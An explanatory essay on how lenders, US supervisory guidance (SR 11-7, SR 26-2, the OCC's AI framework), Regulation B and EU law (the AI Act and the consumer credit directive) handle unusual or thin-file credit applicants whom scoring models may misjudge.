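In manual underwriting, the lender assesses the borrower's equity, credit history, savings and income, considers how the risks combine, and documents its reasoning. Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) makes lenders fully responsible for this judgement. It also recommends DU to lenders that want "a more precise or definitive recommendation", but that doesn't help when DU has already declined the case. Even for loans that DU can assess, Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) warns that the documents DU recommends may not be adequate for every borrower.

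Manual underwriting has stricter rules on credit scores. Fannie Mae generally requires a minimum score of 620 for manually underwritten fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate loans, but sets no minimum for loans that go through DU. Someone with a score of 600 might therefore get a fixed-rate mortgage through DU, but would usually be ineligible if an unusual feature of the loan meant it had to be underwritten manually. The minimum doesn't apply when no borrower on the loan has a score, so on this rule alone, a person with no score can be better placed than a person with a low score from a thin file.

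Some loans have no manual route. Windsor Mortgage's *Prime Jumbo 2 AUS* (2024), a guide to one lender's programme for large mortgages, doesn't allow loans with an "Out of Scope" result. Virginia Housing (2021), a state agency, reported that DU had been returning this result by mistake for one of the agency's programmes, which doesn't permit manual underwriting. The agency had first announced the error in September 2020, and Fannie Mae fixed it some months later. Until then, a lender that accepted the result as correct would have had to turn the applicant away.

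The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, stated in a document filed in 2016 that no borrower should be denied an insured mortgage solely because of the FHA scorecard's risk assessment, whereas applications that the scorecard accepted needed no human review of the borrower's credit. This protects good applicants from wrong refusals but does not prevent wrong approvals, such as A's loan if she typed an extra zero.

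### Who waits and who is refused

Referrals affect people with thin files most. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants have thin files, and the lender refers 30 percent of them and 3 percent of everyone else. Thin-file applicants then make up 300 of the 570 people in the queue. If one in ten people in the queue gives up, because the flat has gone to another buyer or a document is too hard to get, the lender loses 3 percent of its thin-file applicants and 0.3 percent of the rest. Minority applicants more often have thin files, so the delay would probably affect them more too.

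Selective classification can produce this pattern without any detector. Because thin-file scores are noisy, a sensible lender's estimates for these applicants cluster around their group's average. If that average is close to the cut-off, most of the group falls in the band that the lender refers, while people with long records mostly get PDs well above or below the cut-off. Pugnana and Ruggieri also cite earlier work showing that selective classification may amplify unfair decisions.

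Whether a referral harms an applicant depends on what would have happened without it. With a cut-off of 8 percent, the model refuses all 1,000 people with one new card. A review gives the 500 safer ones a chance of a loan, which is worth a few days' delay. But a review can only hurt someone the model would rightly have approved, because it delays the decision and may lead to a mistaken refusal. A lender can reduce this harm by offering such applicants a smaller loan immediately while it decides whether to lend the rest of the amount.

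Delays do the most damage when a lender refers more cases than its staff can review. If reviewers can handle 400 of the 570 cases, and the lender refuses the other 170 when time runs out, about 90 of those refusals will go to thin-file applicants. The lender will then have refused 9 percent of thin-file applicants, compared with 0.9 percent of everyone else, without anyone looking at their applications. A lender in this position should refer fewer people, cutting first the referrals that are least likely to change the decision.

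## What banking supervisors and EU law require

Lenders mostly decide for themselves whether to check for applicants unlike those in a model's training data. American supervisors advise banks on testing and monitoring models, but say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following that advice. The binding rules in the United States and the EU mainly concern the model as a whole, or what applicants can demand after a decision.

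### American guidance on models

In April 2026 three US supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used for fifteen years. All three issued the same new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2.

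It describes testing a model on loans outside its training data (out-of-sample) and on loans from a later period (out-of-time), and checking the quality and relevance of the data. Sound practice includes monitoring whether a model in use still performs as expected when clients, products or market conditions change. Using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, so the bank should consider further analysis first.

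That last point clearly applies to a bank that built its model on salaried employees and now wants to lend to freelancers. It applies less clearly to Applicant B, the newly arrived engineer, because scoring her is part of the model's ordinary purpose. Neither kind of test helps her much, because both need completed loans and so leave out people the bank has never approved.

The SR 26-2 guidance is not enforceable. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this slightly by referring to non-compliance "alone". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. That might cover a model that underestimates defaults across a whole portfolio, but misjudging fifty unusual borrowers would pose little danger to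 a large bank. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Politicians are debating whether supervisors have given up too much power. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged supervisors to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She was concerned about cyber risk from AI, not unfair refusals of credit.

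SR 26-2 recommends that banks that buy a model understand the data the vendor used to develop it, but acknowledges that the vendor may not share the data or the code. Without the data, a bank can test the model on its own borrowers, but it can't count how many people like B the vendor's data contained.

### How the wording on unrepresentative data changed

The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, was more specific about gaps in data. In that document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to track and analyse data that didn't represent their portfolio, so that the model's users would know its limitations. SR 26-2 doesn't use the word "representative" and refers instead to the data's "quality" and "relevance". It also omits several other passages from SR 11-7 that bear on unusual applicants.

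| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Track, analyse and make users aware of the limitations | Assess data quality and relevance |
| Extreme inputs | Test them to find where the model stops working | No specific advice |
| Inputs near or beyond the range where the model works | Monitor for them | Regularly assess the model's limitations |
| Decisions where staff override the model | Analyse the reasons and the results | No specific advice |
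| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |

American supervisors came closest to asking for a detector of out-of-distribution inputs in SR 11-7's passage on input ranges. A bank that followed it should have noticed Applicant A, whose income of 300,000 was far above any in the training data. SR 11-7 also suggested varying several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, which might have exposed the model's weakness on people like B. But a bank could probably have satisfied the old guidance by counting the applications outside the usual range each month, without having to treat them differently.

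Even the old wording compared the data only with the bank's portfolio. Records of approved borrowers can represent that portfolio perfectly and still leave out everyone the bank refused.

The change therefore removes some useful advice but no real protection for rejected applicants. Banks can keep their old checks, and large banks that have already built them may well do so. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models as part of the same revision, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

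### Chatbots and the planned request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which acts by itself. The supervisors called both too new and fast-changing to cover, and said they would ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. In June that request was still only a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, though examiners had begun asking banks how they used AI in lending.

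The request doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 13 November, although another agency could have published one separately. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked for views on how it examines banks' information technology, but that is a different request.

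On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance, SR 26-2, still covers other models. A credit scorecard therefore stays under SR 26-2, and a chatbot that explains loan terms comes under the November framework.

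According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC's framework states that ordinary validation may not be enough for a system that can answer similar prompts differently. It advises banks to verify automated answers in higher-impact situations. Human reviewers need the information, expertise, authority and capacity to reject those answers. This advice is sensible when a customer asks an unusual question, but the framework creates no new duties for banks.

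### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds American lenders, including those that aren't banks. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that her score was too low isn't enough.

Under one method allowed by the regulation's official commentary, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose B gets 5 points for the length of her credit history, 10 for time at her address and 60 for income, while people who just passed average 40, 25 and 35. Her largest shortfalls are 35 points for credit history and 15 for time at her address, so the lender would give her those two reasons.

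Both reasons are true and may help her. She might send the lender her foreign credit report or reapply in a year. But she can't tell from them that the lender has almost no past borrowers with her combination of income and history. A student with an equally short history could receive the same first reason, even if the lender had made thousands of loans to students and could estimate the student's risk well.

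The notice would be more revealing if the lender refused B *because* a detector had flagged her. The commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, so listing only her credit history and address would be misleading. This is another reason for lenders not to refuse applicants automatically when a detector flags them as unfamiliar.

A lender must send a notice only when it makes an adverse decision, so notices can't expose a mistaken approval. If an applicant earns 30,000 but accidentally enters 300,000, she gets her loan and no explanation of why the model rated her low-risk.

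Regulation B also has a rule about data, but only for scoring systems that use an applicant's age. A lender must have built such a system by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and must revalidate it periodically. The rule refers to applicants, which is better than SR 11-7's reference to the portfolio, but it doesn't specify how to classify people whose repayment the lender never saw, and it sets no minimum number of cases for an unusual group.

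### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk and creates binding duties for them. These duties were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027. The classification covers loans to people but not to companies, and it excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

The EU AI Act's duties may not apply to some lenders. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggested that some established uses of logistic regression don't count as AI, so it is uncertain whether the Act covers traditional scorecards. A system already in use before the duties take effect is covered only after a significant change to its design. For lenders that refit a model's weights to newer loans every couple of years, it could matter a great deal whether refitting counts as such a change.

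Article 10 requires covered systems to be trained, validated and tested on data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. This is a better standard for lending than the American one, because lenders use these systems on all applicants, not only those they approve. The developer must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

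But "sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold. A proportional sample can still contain too few members of a small group to estimate their default rate. A regulator could argue that such a sample is insufficient even if the developer argues that it is representative.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Neither article requires the developer to attach an estimate of uncertainty to each probability of default (PD). Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender that retrains its model on loans the model approved has much the same problem, but this duty may not apply if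 each retrained version counts as a separate model.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing unfamiliar cases. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and decide in any particular situation not to use its output. A careful developer could partly meet this requirement by building in an out-of-distribution flag, but the article doesn't require one or require a person to look at every application. An overseer is free to disregard B's score, but won't do so if nothing distinguishes it from thousands of others.

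The lender has duties too, even if it bought the system. It must monitor how the system works, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Banks that follow the existing financial rules on internal governance are treated as meeting the duty to monitor, so the Act leaves much of the everyday supervision of credit models unchanged.

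EU banking law already required representative data for one important use. Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that calculate their capital requirements from their own PDs must use data representative of their "actual obligors or exposures", which again means people and companies they have lent to. The same article requires human review to find errors caused by the model's weaknesses, and the reviewers must consider relevant information that the model doesn't use. B needs this kind of review, but the rule exists to stop banks from holding too little capital and gives her no right to one.

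### The right to human intervention

Article 18 of the EU's new consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, gives applicants rights when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an applicant must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

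This right is broader in one respect than the one in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, because the GDPR right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A lender can't avoid the directive by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. But the directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000.

B's right to express her view may be more useful to her than the explanation. She can show the lender her foreign bank statements, but she has to know that they would help, and the lender doesn't have to change its decision.

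The explanation EU law requires has the same weakness as the American list of reasons. In a 2025 case about the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and suggested that the explanation could show how different data would have changed the result. A lender could truthfully tell B that the model would have approved her with ten years of credit history, without telling her how little evidence the model had about applicants with only four months.

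### Passing on average

None of these rules requires a lender to detect unfamiliar applicants case by case. The American guidance doesn't bind banks, the AI Act sets data, accuracy and oversight requirements for the system as a whole, and the directive gives individuals a review only if they ask for one.

A lender can pass a test on its whole portfolio while badly misjudging a small group, such as newcomers, whose extra defaults barely change the total. SR 11-7 stated that back-testing is meant "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

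The AI Act's references to particular groups give regulators some basis for asking lenders to test newcomers separately, which may be its most useful contribution here. But separate tests only work for groups that someone has defined and that have enough completed loans.

A legal duty to detect unfamiliar applications would be hard to write well. Regulators would have to define "unfamiliar" and decide how many false alarms to accept, and a lender could comply by refusing everyone it flagged. It would be easier to require lenders to record roughly how many similar completed loans supported each automated refusal, and to disclose that number when an applicant asks for a review. The number would depend on how the lender measured similarity, but B and her reviewer would at least know whether the refusal was based on thousands of past borrowers or almost none.
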